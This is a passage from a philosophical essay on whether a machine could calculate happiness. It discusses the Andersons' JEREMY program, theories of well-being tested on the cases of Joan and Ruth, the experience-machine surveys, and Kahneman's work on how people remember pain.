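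The Andersons' premise is only that a designer can build an impartial machine, which may still be true. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. So designers can move a model's choices towards a target, although the target here was majority opinion, not equal weight for everyone. A designer could also ask the language model only for estimates and leave the adding to a program like JEREMY. The addition would then be impartial, if different people's pleasures share a common unit. But if the model tends to rate one nationality's suffering higher than another's, its estimates will still bias the total.

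### Whether partiality is always a mistake

Under hedonistic act utilitarianism, partiality is a defect, at least when someone is adding up total happiness, but partial behaviour can still be right. Parents usually know what their own children need and are there to provide it, so the world is probably happier when parents look after their own children than when everybody looks after children in general.

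Many people think partiality needs no such excuse. Suppose a father can spend Saturday at his daughter's school play or cheering up patients on a hospital ward, which would produce more happiness in total. Few of us would say he does wrong by going to the play.

The Andersons' later work allows for obligations to particular people. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes someone who has promised to clean the gutters on her elderly parents' house. A friend to whom she owes a favour then calls to say that her car has broken down. Both the promise and the favour count. A calculation based only on the pleasure each action would bring leaves out why her parents and her friend have a claim on her.

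A robot need not have favourites, since it has no parents and owes no old favours, and so lacks many of the usual grounds for partiality. Della Foresta imagines a self-driving car that always protects its own occupant because partiality appeals to buyers, and he shows that it can leave more people hurt than a car that counts everyone equally. Appeal to buyers seems a poor reason for partiality. But a machine that advises people has to deal with their relationships, and if it told the father to skip the play, its impartiality would be a fault.

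### Killing one to save five

Anderson and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection. They write that most ethicists think hedonistic act utilitarianism can permit violating individual rights when this would produce the best total. One could construct a case in which it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. If each death counts as "very displeasurable, very likely", JEREMY's arithmetic favours killing the one, which scores −1.6, over letting the five die, which scores −8. Better data about how everyone would feel might change these numbers, but it would not add a right not to be killed, because the formula does not include rights.

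Della Foresta accepts this kind of result. In his main example, he calls it morally obligatory for a car carrying one person to drive off a crowded motorway so that a car carrying five can escape a collision. He values consequentialism partly because a single principle always gives an answer, while several duties can conflict. But always getting an answer is an advantage only if the answers are acceptable.

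A utilitarian could also say that nobody should decide such cases by calculation, since people who are willing to kill whenever the sum favours it will often get the sum wrong. This is a reasonable defence for human beings, but it weakens as the estimates improve, because there is less reason to distrust the total. The rights objection is therefore most pressing for the kind of machine that the Andersons' argument describes, one with excellent estimates.

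The Andersons turned instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. He suggested seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Happiness still matters, mainly through the duties to do good and avoid harm. Anderson and colleagues treat avoiding harm as the stronger duty, to account for the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

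Ross offered only intuition for resolving conflicts between duties, which is little help to a programmer. The Andersons and Armen therefore had a program learn from cases on which ethicists agree. They chose a dilemma in which a patient refuses treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored each action from −2 to 2 on respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. This gave 18 possible cases, and the program learned a principle from the answers to four of them that also covered the other 14. The principle is that a doctor should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either some avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit. The method depends on agreement among ethicists, and the Andersons think machines should probably not act where ethicists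 disagree.

In one of these cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and he understands the consequences. Accepting his refusal scores 2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Trying again to persuade him scores −1, 1 and 1. The totals are 0 for accepting and 1 for trying again, so simple addition favours pressing him. The ethicists say the doctor should accept his decision, and the principle the program learned gives the same answer. The answer doesn't change even if the patient will probably die without the antibiotic. A machine might correctly predict that he would be happier if he took it, but the doctor should still accept his refusal.

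## What happiness is, and what each account would have a machine measure

JEREMY's user decided that Ann would find the party "very pleasurable", and the program used that rating in its calculation. A machine that made its own estimates would need an account of happiness, and philosophers disagree about which account is right. Some would have it measure pleasant feelings. Others would have it measure a healthy emotional condition, a favourable view of one's life, fulfilled desires, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. The choice matters because the same person can do well by one standard and badly by another.

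Suppose a woman called Joan is cheerful on most days and rates her life 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 in a survey. Above all, she wants the people close to her to love her, and she believes they do. In fact, her husband and friends dislike her and pretend to love her because she is rich, and she will never find out.

### Happiness and well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) explains that philosophers use the word "happiness" to mean either a state of mind or a life that goes well for the person living it. Most philosophers now call the second well-being. Psychology can study whether someone is in a certain state of mind, but whether her life goes well for her is a question about value, and two people who agree on every fact about her may still answer it differently.

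Well-being covers only what is good for someone in itself. Money doesn't qualify because it is valuable only as a means to other things, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out. Well-being also differs from being a good person. In *The folk concept of the good life*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) gave people short stories about characters who wronged outsiders with their society's approval. For a large majority, a character's badness strongly lowered their judgement of whether he had a "good life" but did not affect whether they called him happy or high in well-being.

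The encyclopedia's entry on happiness describes Ned, a character rather like Joan. His wife and friends secretly hate him. After learning this, we can still call Ned happy, but we no longer infer from his happiness that he is doing well.

Hedonism can be a theory of happiness, of well-being or of both. Accounts based on emotional condition or life satisfaction are mainly theories of happiness, while those based on desires or lists of goods are theories of well-being. The Andersons' utilitarian machine needs a theory of well-being, because it is designed to pursue pleasure on the assumption that nothing else is good in itself.

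### Pleasure as a sensation

Hedonists about happiness identify it with net pleasure, and hedonists about well-being add that nothing else makes a life better or worse for the person living it. Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a kind of sensation. On the hedonist account of happiness, a machine would need to measure how good or bad Joan feels from moment to moment, in some unit. Joan feels good most of the time, so her score is high.

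The best argument for hedonism is that it's hard to see how anything could benefit a person who got no enjoyment from it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* reports an old objection that eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo don't seem to share any one feeling. If so, a sensor built to detect the feeling of pleasure would have no single feeling to detect. A hedonist can reply that experiences this different could still all be pleasures, just as red and blue are both colours.

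A harder case for Bentham's version is that of a soul waiting to be born, who can choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster that barely feels anything but has a faint, steady pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life contains 10 units of net pleasure a year, or 800 in all, and the oyster's contains 0.001 units a year. If the oyster lives for more than 800,000 years, its life contains more pleasure in total, so it is the better life by Bentham's measure. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some are willing to accept the oyster's.

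John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most famous follower, answered this kind of objection by giving pleasures a quality as well as an intensity and a duration. He thought some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are "higher", and by their nature worth more than any amount of the "lower" pleasures we share with animals. To tell them apart, he suggested looking at the choices of "competent judges", people who have experienced both.

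The machine could not then learn a pleasure's quality from its strength and length, so it would have to study the choices of people who know both kinds. It also could not score both kinds on JEREMY's scale, because enough lower pleasures would always outweigh a higher one. It would have to compare actions by their higher pleasures and consider the lower ones only to break a tie. Taken literally, this rule would rank one more page of Shakespeare above a lifetime of good dinners, which is about as hard to believe as the oyster example.

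Critics also say that Mill gave up hedonism. If higher pleasures are better because they are noble, then nobility matters as well as pleasure. A defender can reply that nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant, and that only the pleasantness counts. According to the encyclopedia's entry on well-being, this reply is consistent but leaves open how nobility could have that effect, and why Mill didn't simply call nobility good in itself.

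### Pleasure as an attitude

Fred Feldman, an American philosopher, defended a different kind of hedonism in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). He held that the pleasure that matters is an attitude, which we have when we enjoy something or are glad about it. Shur explains in *What is Good for Spock?* that Feldman compares this attitude to hope, fear and belief, which are also directed at something. On this view, the warmth of a bath is good for the bather only because she is pleased to feel it.

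This explains what hamburgers and Shakespeare have in common without requiring a shared sensation, because people can take the same attitude to very different things. It also allows for someone of Stoic tastes who has few bodily pleasures and is content without them.

A machine would then need data on what Joan is pleased about and how strongly, not just on how good she feels. It would also need her reasons, because Feldman left "extrinsic" attitudinal pleasure out of the total, according to *On Feldman's Theory of Happiness* (2009). If Joan is pleased that her train is on time only because she will get to lunch sooner, her pleasure in the train presumably doesn't count. The article finds no strong reason to exclude extrinsic pleasure.

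The hardest cases for Feldman are moods that don't seem to be about anything. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* notes that moods often have no object, according to both psychologists and common sense. Someone can wake up cheerful without being cheerful about anything. The review also uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a rider who is pleased that she is getting her exercise but doesn't enjoy the riding. On Feldman's account, enjoying the exercise and being pleased that it is happening are the same attitude, so she would both have it and lack it.

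Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything, and suggests Feldman could say that the attitude itself has a feeling. This is probably Feldman's best reply, because he could then say that the rider lacks the feeling of enjoyment while she rides. But it brings back the question of whether all pleasures share a feeling.

Joan is pleased about her marriage and her friendships, so she scores high again. Feldman also proposed versions of his theory that adjust a pleasure's value for the truth of its object. In these versions, Joan's pleasure in her husband's love would be worth little, because he doesn't love her. Feldman didn't think the hedonist needs this adjustment. If the deception upsets Joan, the hedonist has already counted her distress. If it doesn't, those of us who pity her are looking at her life from outside instead of imagining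 living it.

### Happiness as emotional condition

Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, argued that hedonism includes too much, because many pleasures do nothing to make us happy. Eating a cracker is pleasant, but few people are happier for it. Dan Haybron, also an American philosopher, identifies happiness with a person's emotional condition as a whole. On one version of this view, three groups of states count:

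- endorsement, such as joy as opposed to sadness;
- engagement, such as a sense of vitality or absorption in a task;
- attunement, such as tranquillity and confidence.

In *The emotional state theory of happiness*, Besser distinguishes "central" feelings, which help sustain a person's happiness, from "peripheral" ones, which may feel good but are superficial.

The best example in favor of this account is a woman in deep distress who keeps herself so busy that most of her time is pleasant, and who breaks down in tears only in occasional quiet moments. A machine that sampled her feelings at random moments would nearly always record enjoyment, so a hedonist might have to call her happy. Haybron's account avoids this conclusion because it counts her underlying distress.

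Haybron counts mood propensity, roughly a person's disposition to have certain moods rather than others, as part of happiness. To measure it, a machine would need to look beyond present feelings and follow someone for weeks to see, for instance, how quickly her mood recovers after a setback.

Mood propensity is also the most disputed part of the theory. A man might panic easily but live so quietly that nothing ever sets him off. He would feel as good as his steadier neighbour, and it seems odd to call him less happy because of panics he never has. Several philosophers think that propensities should not count. The theory could drop them and keep moods and deeper emotions, which would still explain the case of the busy woman. Haybron has kept propensities. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (2022), he introduces a category of "functional conditions" to deal with difficulties about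 what kind of state happiness is.

If Joan is as confident and calm as she is cheerful, she does well on this account. We can stipulate that no part of her senses the truth and is uneasy.

### Satisfaction with life

On the life satisfaction account, a person is happy if she has a favourable attitude to her life as a whole. The psychologist Ed Diener developed a questionnaire to measure this, in which people rate their agreement with five statements about their lives from 1 to 7. The philosopher Wayne Sumner defended a richer version, which the encyclopedia's entry on happiness suggests classing as a hybrid theory, one that combines satisfaction with feeling.

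This account has two advantages over those based on feeling. It includes the shape of a life, which matters to many of us, since we prefer a happy ending to a happy middle. It also includes whatever the person herself cares about. An artist may suffer a great deal, consider this unimportant, and wholeheartedly affirm her life because her work is going well. A machine that measured only her feelings would rate her as miserable and miss what matters most to her. But calling her happy sounds wrong to many people.

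Here the machine needs a judgement that the person would stand by after some thought. But such judgements depend on the standard people use. Haybron has argued that someone's values may leave that standard almost entirely open, so that she could reasonably rate the same life 4 or 7. People in one country might report high satisfaction just because they are content with anything short of agony, while people in another might report less but have more of what they care about. A cancer patient might become more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis because he has come to value gratitude, and still think that he was better off before.

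Defenders can respond by accepting only some judgements. They might build the total from a person's satisfaction with particular things, such as her work and her marriage, or count only judgements that rest on the relevant facts. Joan's 8 would not meet the second condition. It is sincere, but she would probably give a much lower number if she knew about her husband. The machine could no longer just ask her, and would have to estimate a judgement she has never made. It remains open for now whether anyone but Joan could settle what that judgement would be.

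### The experience machine

The accounts so far depend only on Joan's state of mind, so she does well on them unless a theorist adds a condition about truth. Robert Nozick's experience machine tests whether state of mind is enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank without knowing it. If only the quality of your experiences matters, you should plug in for life. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and for decades many philosophers thought this refusal came close to refuting hedonism.

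Surveys offer Nozick some support, but people can have many reasons for refusing the machine. In Weijers's (2013) *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) preferred reality when asked a version of Nozick's question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to their families, which are irrelevant to what would be best for oneself.

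The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected a simpler explanation, status quo bias, which is a preference for keeping things as they are. In a study published in 2010, he asked students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine and could leave. When life outside meant a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 wanted to leave. When it meant the life of a millionaire in Monaco, about half still preferred the machine. If people valued reality as highly as Nozick thought, we would expect more of them to choose Monaco.

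But this version makes the machine the status quo, so the same bias now favours the machine, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Weijers reports the further criticism that De Brigard's stories treat relationships differently from Nozick's. Someone may be reluctant to leave the machine because she would lose the people she knows, even if she cares very much about reality.

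Weijers therefore asked about a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences had come from the machine. About 55 per cent of the students thought the machine would be best for him. In an earlier round, 60 per cent chose the machine for a Boris with this divided past, compared with 48 per cent for a Boris without it, which suggests that the status quo has some influence on its own. Weijers concluded that his fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only states of mind matter.

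Rowland pointed out that Boris's life in the machine was far more enjoyable, so people could value reality for its own sake and still think so much extra pleasure outweighed it. When he changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality.

A convinced hedonist would call the two lives equally good, but the form didn't allow that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this flaw severe, though Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Another problem is that both lives in this version are equally pleasant, so someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters loses nothing by choosing reality, and gains something if she is wrong. She would make the same choice as someone who cares deeply about reality.

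The wording of the question also matters. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world, so taking it may mean giving up less. The debate continues, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, cites people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

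The surveys have weakened Nozick's argument considerably, but they haven't shown that people care only about how life feels. They suggest that many people think contact with reality is good for them but would give it up for enough pleasure. This bears on Joan, whose case is closer to Rowland's version than to Nozick's. If another woman had exactly the same experiences but her husband and friends really did love her, most of us would say that she had the better life. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements influence our answers to comparisons of this kind. In Joan's case, we may be reacting to her husband's cruelty and not to any loss of hers. That is possible, but the other woman's life still seems better if we imagine that Joan's husband is weak and lonely and means her no harm.

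### Getting what one wants

Desire theories explain directly why Joan's life is worse. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's definition, that what would be best for someone is what would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. On the standard version, a desire is fulfilled when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not they know it. Joan wants the people close to her to love her. They don't, so her most important desire is unfulfilled and her score is low.

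This view is attractive because it lets each person set her own priorities, but how well she does still depends on whether she actually gets what she wants. The suffering artist does well if she wants to make good paintings and her paintings are good. The theory also explains why the experience machine would usually be bad for people, since most want to live in reality. But it implies that the machine would be good for the minority who want to plug in.

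A machine would need to determine what Joan wants, how much she wants it, and whether she has it. Her husband's private messages would help with the last step, but a brain scan would not. A machine with access to those messages would have more information about how Joan's life is going than she does.

Some theorists count a desire as fulfilled when the person believes that it is, which would give Joan a high score again. This version of desire theory is much closer to life satisfaction theory. The working paper *Life satisfaction theories* goes further and argues that life satisfaction theories are really "global" desire theories.

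The hardest case for desire theories is someone who has adapted to deprivation. Ruth's family took her out of school when she was nine, and they have never let her work or travel. She minded at first, but over the years she came to want little beyond what she has. Now she is cheerful and rates her life 8 out of 10, the same as Joan. Judged by her present desires, she is doing very well, and her score could have been the same if her family had let her go to school and become a doctor.

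Parfit's words "throughout his life" help a little, because Ruth's childhood wish to stay at school still counts against the way she has lived. But they don't help a girl who grew up without ever hearing of school. A better reply is to count only informed desires, those a person would have if she knew the alternatives and could picture them properly. Ruth might then want an education after all. However, the machine would have to guess what she would want after a life she hasn't had, and nobody could check its answer directly.

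Happier Lives Institute describes a more general objection to desire theories, that we want friendship because it is valuable, and our wanting it isn't what makes it so. If that's right, it might be better to measure whether people have friends and leave out whether they want them.

### Lists of goods

Objective list theories hold that some things make a person's life go better even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. The usual candidates are success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health. Ruth lacks much of the knowledge she could have had. Joan lacks real friends and is wrong about the most important people in her life. Both may be in excellent health, so an objective list does not have to rate either life as bad overall. The strongest point in its favour is that it can explain what is missing from each.

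The natural counterexample is someone who has everything on the list and enjoys none of it. A successful, healthy scholar with loyal friends might find his work dull and his friends tiresome, and wish he were doing almost anything else. It sounds strange to tell him that his life is going very well. The usual reply is to add enjoyment to the list, so that he lacks something important. A more thorough reply is that knowledge and friendship benefit a person only when she appreciates them, but this gives up the claim that goods can benefit people who neither want nor enjoy them.

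A machine could collect many of the facts that such a theory needs, such as test results and medical records. But someone has to write the list first. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment only partly matches the philosophers' list. Someone also has to decide how much each item counts. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory would explain how to compare such different goods, because so much depends on context.

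### Why more data would not settle the matter

The table shows how Joan and Ruth come out.

| Account | What a machine would need | Joan (deceived) | Ruth (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure as a sensation | readings of feeling over time | high | high |
| Pleasure as an attitude | what she is pleased about, why, and how strongly | high, but low if false pleasures count for less | high |
| Emotional condition | her moods over time and how easily they change | high | high |
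| Life satisfaction | her considered judgement of her life | high, but probably low if the judgement must be informed | high, but uncertain if the judgement must be informed |
| Fulfilment of desires | what she wants, and whether she has it | low | high, but perhaps low if only informed desires count |
| Objective list | a list of goods with weights, and whether she has them | low on friendship and knowledge | low on knowledge |

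The entries in Joan's column conflict even though we already know how she feels, what she thinks of her life, what she wants and what her husband says behind her back. A machine that recorded all this in perfect detail for every minute of her life could fill in every row more precisely, and a faster machine could do it sooner, but we still wouldn't know which row shows how well her life is going.

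A worldwide survey from 2010, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that income had a correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings of their lives but only 0.17 with their positive feelings. Both figures may be accurate, but a machine calculating how much money matters for happiness would get a different answer from each, and surveying more people wouldn't show which one to use.

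Asking people about many cases like Joan's would not be enough to establish which account is right. If nine people in ten said that deception makes her life worse, the survey would show what they think, but it would take a further argument to show that they are right. Evidence can still be useful. The experience machine surveys, a small attempt at this approach, gave philosophers good reason to trust Nozick's argument less. Psychology might also find that pleasure is several different processes, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to measure it as a single feeling.

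Combining the accounts still leaves us with a choice between them. Many psychologists measure "subjective well-being", which includes both life satisfaction and feelings. Suppose the suffering artist scores 2 out of 10 for feeling and 9 for satisfaction. With equal weights she gets 5.5, but she gets 3.4 if feeling has a weight of 0.8 and 7.6 if satisfaction does. We can't work out the right weights from her scores. We could ask her, but then we would already be siding with the accounts that go by a person's own priorities.

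### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Perhaps we don't need to find the one true account. The encyclopedia's entry on happiness suggests asking which conception best serves our interest in the subject, and our interests vary. A hospital that wants to know whether a new painkiller works should measure how patients feel, and doesn't need to ask whether their friends are sincere. A doctor checking Joan for depression should look at her emotional condition. A government that wants to know whether girls like Ruth are getting a fair start should probably count their years of schooling rather than rely on how satisfied they are.

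This is a sensible way to run a hospital or a survey, and it makes the philosophical disagreement much less of an obstacle to useful work. It also explains why crude measures can be good enough. Most cheerful people are not in Joan's position, so cheerfulness is often an adequate rough measure of well-being for someone who only wants to know which of two large groups is doing better.

But a purpose has to be fairly narrow to determine which measure to use. Suppose a cousin discovers how Joan's husband really feels and asks a machine whether it would be good for Joan to know. If the machine measures feelings, it will probably advise silence, since the truth would make her miserable for a long time. If it measures the fulfilment of her desires, it might advise telling her, because she could then look for people who would love her. The cousin wants to do what is best for Joan, but that purpose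 doesn't determine which measure the machine should use. The Andersons' machine would have the same problem, since its purpose is to do what is best for everyone.

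## Putting happiness on a scale and adding it up over time

Even if a designer agrees with Bentham and the Andersons that only pleasure and displeasure count, JEREMY still needs numbers for them. Its scale from 2 to −2 assumes that a higher number means a better feeling and that zero means a feeling that is neither good nor bad. The step from 0 to 1 also has to be as large as the step from 1 to 2, or the scale has no fixed unit. And because feelings last for different lengths of time, the program needs a rule for combining a whole evening of them into one number.

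### Edgeworth's hedonimeter

In 1881 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would continually register the level of a person's pleasure and draw it as a curve on a moving surface. A straight line would mark zero, and the area between the curve and that line would give the quantity of happiness between two moments. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) quotes his description.

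Two years earlier, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, Edgeworth had proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. If the pleasure of a concert is three times as many noticeable steps above zero as the pleasure of a cup of tea, one hour of the concert is worth three hours of tea. He wrote total happiness as a triple integral, ∫∫∫ dn dt dp, which adds up the noticeable steps (dp) over every instant (dt) and every person (dn).

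Edgeworth argued that all noticeable steps in pleasure are the same size, because someone could prefer one step to another only if it contained more pleasure, and then it would really be two steps. This doesn't seem to follow. Ann may be unable to notice anything smaller than a certain step, but that doesn't show that all her smallest steps contain equal amounts of pleasure.

Simple sensations raise the same problem. Suppose Ann can just notice a 10 per cent increase in the sugar in her tea. Doubling the sugar then takes about seven noticeable steps, whether she goes from one spoonful to two or from two to four. But Kahneman and colleagues report that when people rate the strength of a sensation directly, their ratings often follow a power of the physical amount. If Ann's ratings equal the square root of the number of spoonfuls, going from one to two adds 0.41 to her rating and going from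 two to four adds 0.59. So even for sugar, the size of a step depends on the method. Edgeworth offered his principle as a practical axiom and didn't claim it could withstand every philosophical objection.

### When total happiness is the area under the curve

Economists later gave up on measuring feelings and used "utility" to mean the strength of people's preferences. Their interest in feelings began to return only in the 1970s, according to Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*. The psychologist Kahneman and his co-authors wanted to bring back Bentham's meaning of "utility", and they worked out when Edgeworth's area is the right measure.

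Let u(t) be a person's momentary happiness at time t, positive when she feels good and negative when she feels bad. For an experience that lasts from time 0 to time T, Edgeworth's rule is:

total happiness = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

If Ann spends an hour at level 3 and then half an hour at −2, her total is (3 × 1) + (−2 × 0.5) = 2.

Kahneman and colleagues start from a ranking of experiences from worse to better and impose three conditions on it:

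- adding a neutral stretch to an experience makes it neither better nor worse;
- raising someone's happiness at any moment never makes the experience worse;
- replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after.

Given some technical assumptions, they prove that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when it orders experiences by ∫ v(u(t)) dt. The function v converts each rating into a value, never decreases as ratings rise, and gives a neutral feeling the value 0. To get the plain area, ∫ u(t) dt, they need a further condition that the order of two experiences stays the same when both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time. The ratings then already have equal steps, so v is unnecessary.

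The first result requires only that the ratings be in the right order and have a known zero. The unit comes from time. If one hour of "very pleasurable" is exactly as good for Ann as three hours of "somewhat pleasurable", then "very" is worth three times "somewhat". But someone has to judge how many milder hours equal the better one. Two people could both meet all three conditions while one judged the hour to be worth three milder hours and the other only two. The theorem shows that any consistent ranking has a unit, but it doesn't determine which ranking a machine should use.

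On this rule, neither the order of the moments nor their date matters, so Bentham's propinquity, or how soon a pleasure comes, is left out. Kahneman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a total isn't a view from any particular moment. Someone deciding today may care more about tonight's drinks than about tomorrow's hangover, but the hangover counts no less toward the total for coming later. If it lasts three times as long as the fun, the fun must be on average more than three times as intense as the misery for the night to be good on balance.

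The third condition is the easiest to doubt, because experiences affect each other. A long walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the condition applies to feelings, not activities. If tennis makes the walk tiring, Ann's ratings during the walk will already be lower, so the total will include that effect.

This handles tired legs well, but it is less convincing for a whole life. Two lives could contain exactly the same moments, with one rising from misery to joy and the other falling from joy to misery. The area under both curves would be the same, but many of us would choose the rising life. A hedonist can reply that we are imagining hope in one life and disappointment in the other, and that the curves should already include those feelings. That is a good reply to some people, but anyone who still prefers the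 rising life after making this correction cares about something besides how the moments feel. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 article on the same theory, makes the related argument that it may be hard to find stretches of life that we can measure completely and that don't depend on the other stretches we combine them with.

The zero point matters whenever experiences differ in length. Suppose Ann rates a two-hour film 3 throughout and a one-hour concert 5, on a scale that starts at 0. If 0 is neutral, the film has the higher total, 6 to 5. If she feels neutral at 2, the film is one point above neutral for two hours and the concert is three points above it for one, so the concert has the higher total, 3 to 2.

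Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognise the neutral point, which they compare to temperature. Someone puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, and after a while both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral differs between the hands, but the neutral feeling is the same. They also assume that Ann uses her scale in the same way throughout, and concede that this is likely to fail in extreme cases, such as comparing a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

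Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, defined a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of her momentary happiness during it, rather than the total. When two periods are the same length, the one with the higher total also has the higher average, but this may not be true when their lengths differ. For example, three hours at level 6 have a total of 18 and an average of 6. Adding a pleasant but milder hour at level 2 raises the total to 20 and lowers the average to 5.

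### What people remember

No instrument measures pleasure directly, so the usual way to find out how an experience felt is to ask about it afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues describe experiments, most of which Kahneman helped conduct, that suggest people's answers barely reflect how long the experience lasted.

In one study, patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible instrument. Afterwards they rated the total amount of pain on a 10-point scale. The procedures varied widely in length, averaging 23 minutes with a standard deviation of 13 minutes, but the correlation between length and the later rating was only 0.03. The average of the pain at its worst moment and at the end predicted the rating much better, with a correlation of 0.67. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule, and they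 call the lack of any clear effect of length "duration neglect". Doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure took, with a correlation of 0.05.

If the rule is right, adding mild pain to the end of a painful experience can improve the memory of it. The table shows how, with one pain rating per minute.

| Pain in each minute | Total pain | Worst moment | Last moment | Average of worst and last |
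|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4, 8, 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The longer procedure contains all the pain of the shorter one and another minute besides, yet the patient should remember it as less bad.

Redelmeier and Kahneman tested this on 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination, without telling the patients. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many it hurt less than what came before. Patients who had the extra minute rated the whole procedure clearly better than the other half did.

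The cold-water experiment tested whether people would also choose the extra pain. In the short trial, each of 32 participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. Half did the short trial first. The experimenters then told participants there would be a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Sixty-nine per cent chose the long trial.

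The participants also recorded their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, it dropped noticeably during the extra half-minute, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Of the 11 whose pain hardly changed, only 5 chose the long trial. The peak-end rule predicts this difference. When 37 new participants did the experiment without recording their pain, 65 per cent chose the long trial.

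These people do seem to care how long pain lasts, which suggests that duration neglect is a mistake rather than a preference we should respect. Most of the participants could say correctly how long each trial had lasted, and all of them pulled their hand out as soon as they were allowed to. In other experiments, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. So people agree that less pain is better when they compare the trials directly, but fail to apply this when they choose from memory.

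Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments have limits. The episodes were all short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant with unpleasant moments. We can therefore learn little from them about how someone looks back on a ten-year marriage.

Memories also affect later happiness. A patient who remembers her colonoscopy as horrible may dread the next one or refuse it, and refusing could seriously harm her if she has a cancer that the doctors would have found. The trial with 682 patients was meant to test whether a milder memory would make people more willing to come back. Edgeworth's area includes the later dread and illness, so it could come out better with the extra minute, but only because of these effects.

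JEREMY could go wrong if its user relies on memories. If the last party ended with Ann's favourite song after four dull hours, she may well tell the host that it was very pleasurable. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an experience lasted and how it felt on average. The Andersons' 2007 formula has separate terms for intensity and duration, so the user can enter both answers.

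### Ann and Ben with a different unit

JEREMY gives "very pleasurable" twice the value of "somewhat pleasurable". Nothing that the user enters about Ann supports this ratio, and the recommendation depends on it. Let "very pleasurable" be worth v and leave the other values alone:

party = 0.8v − 0.5

dinner = 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3

The party wins when 0.8v is greater than 1.8, so v must be greater than 2.25. The party scores 1.1 and loses with JEREMY's v of 2, but scores 1.9 and wins with a v of 3. The user has typed the same words in both cases, and the feelings are in the same order.

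The result also depends on how displeasure is weighed against pleasure. If "somewhat displeasurable" counts as −2 instead of −1, v has to be above 2.875 for the party to score higher. Kahneman and colleagues say that a scale running from extreme distress to extreme pleasure is really two scales that meet at the neutral point, and the two could have different units.

Ranking pleasures by size is enough only in easy cases. If Ann and Ben would both certainly enjoy the dinner more, the dinner is the better choice however we space the numbers. If one person gains and the other loses, or a larger pleasure is less likely than a smaller one, JEREMY also has to measure how large the differences are.

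### Whether survey answers give more than an order

Researchers who study happiness with surveys have the same problem, and they often use answers even coarser than JEREMY's. American surveys, for example, commonly ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argued that such answers are almost never enough to show which of two groups is happier on average. They considered two groups like these:

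| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

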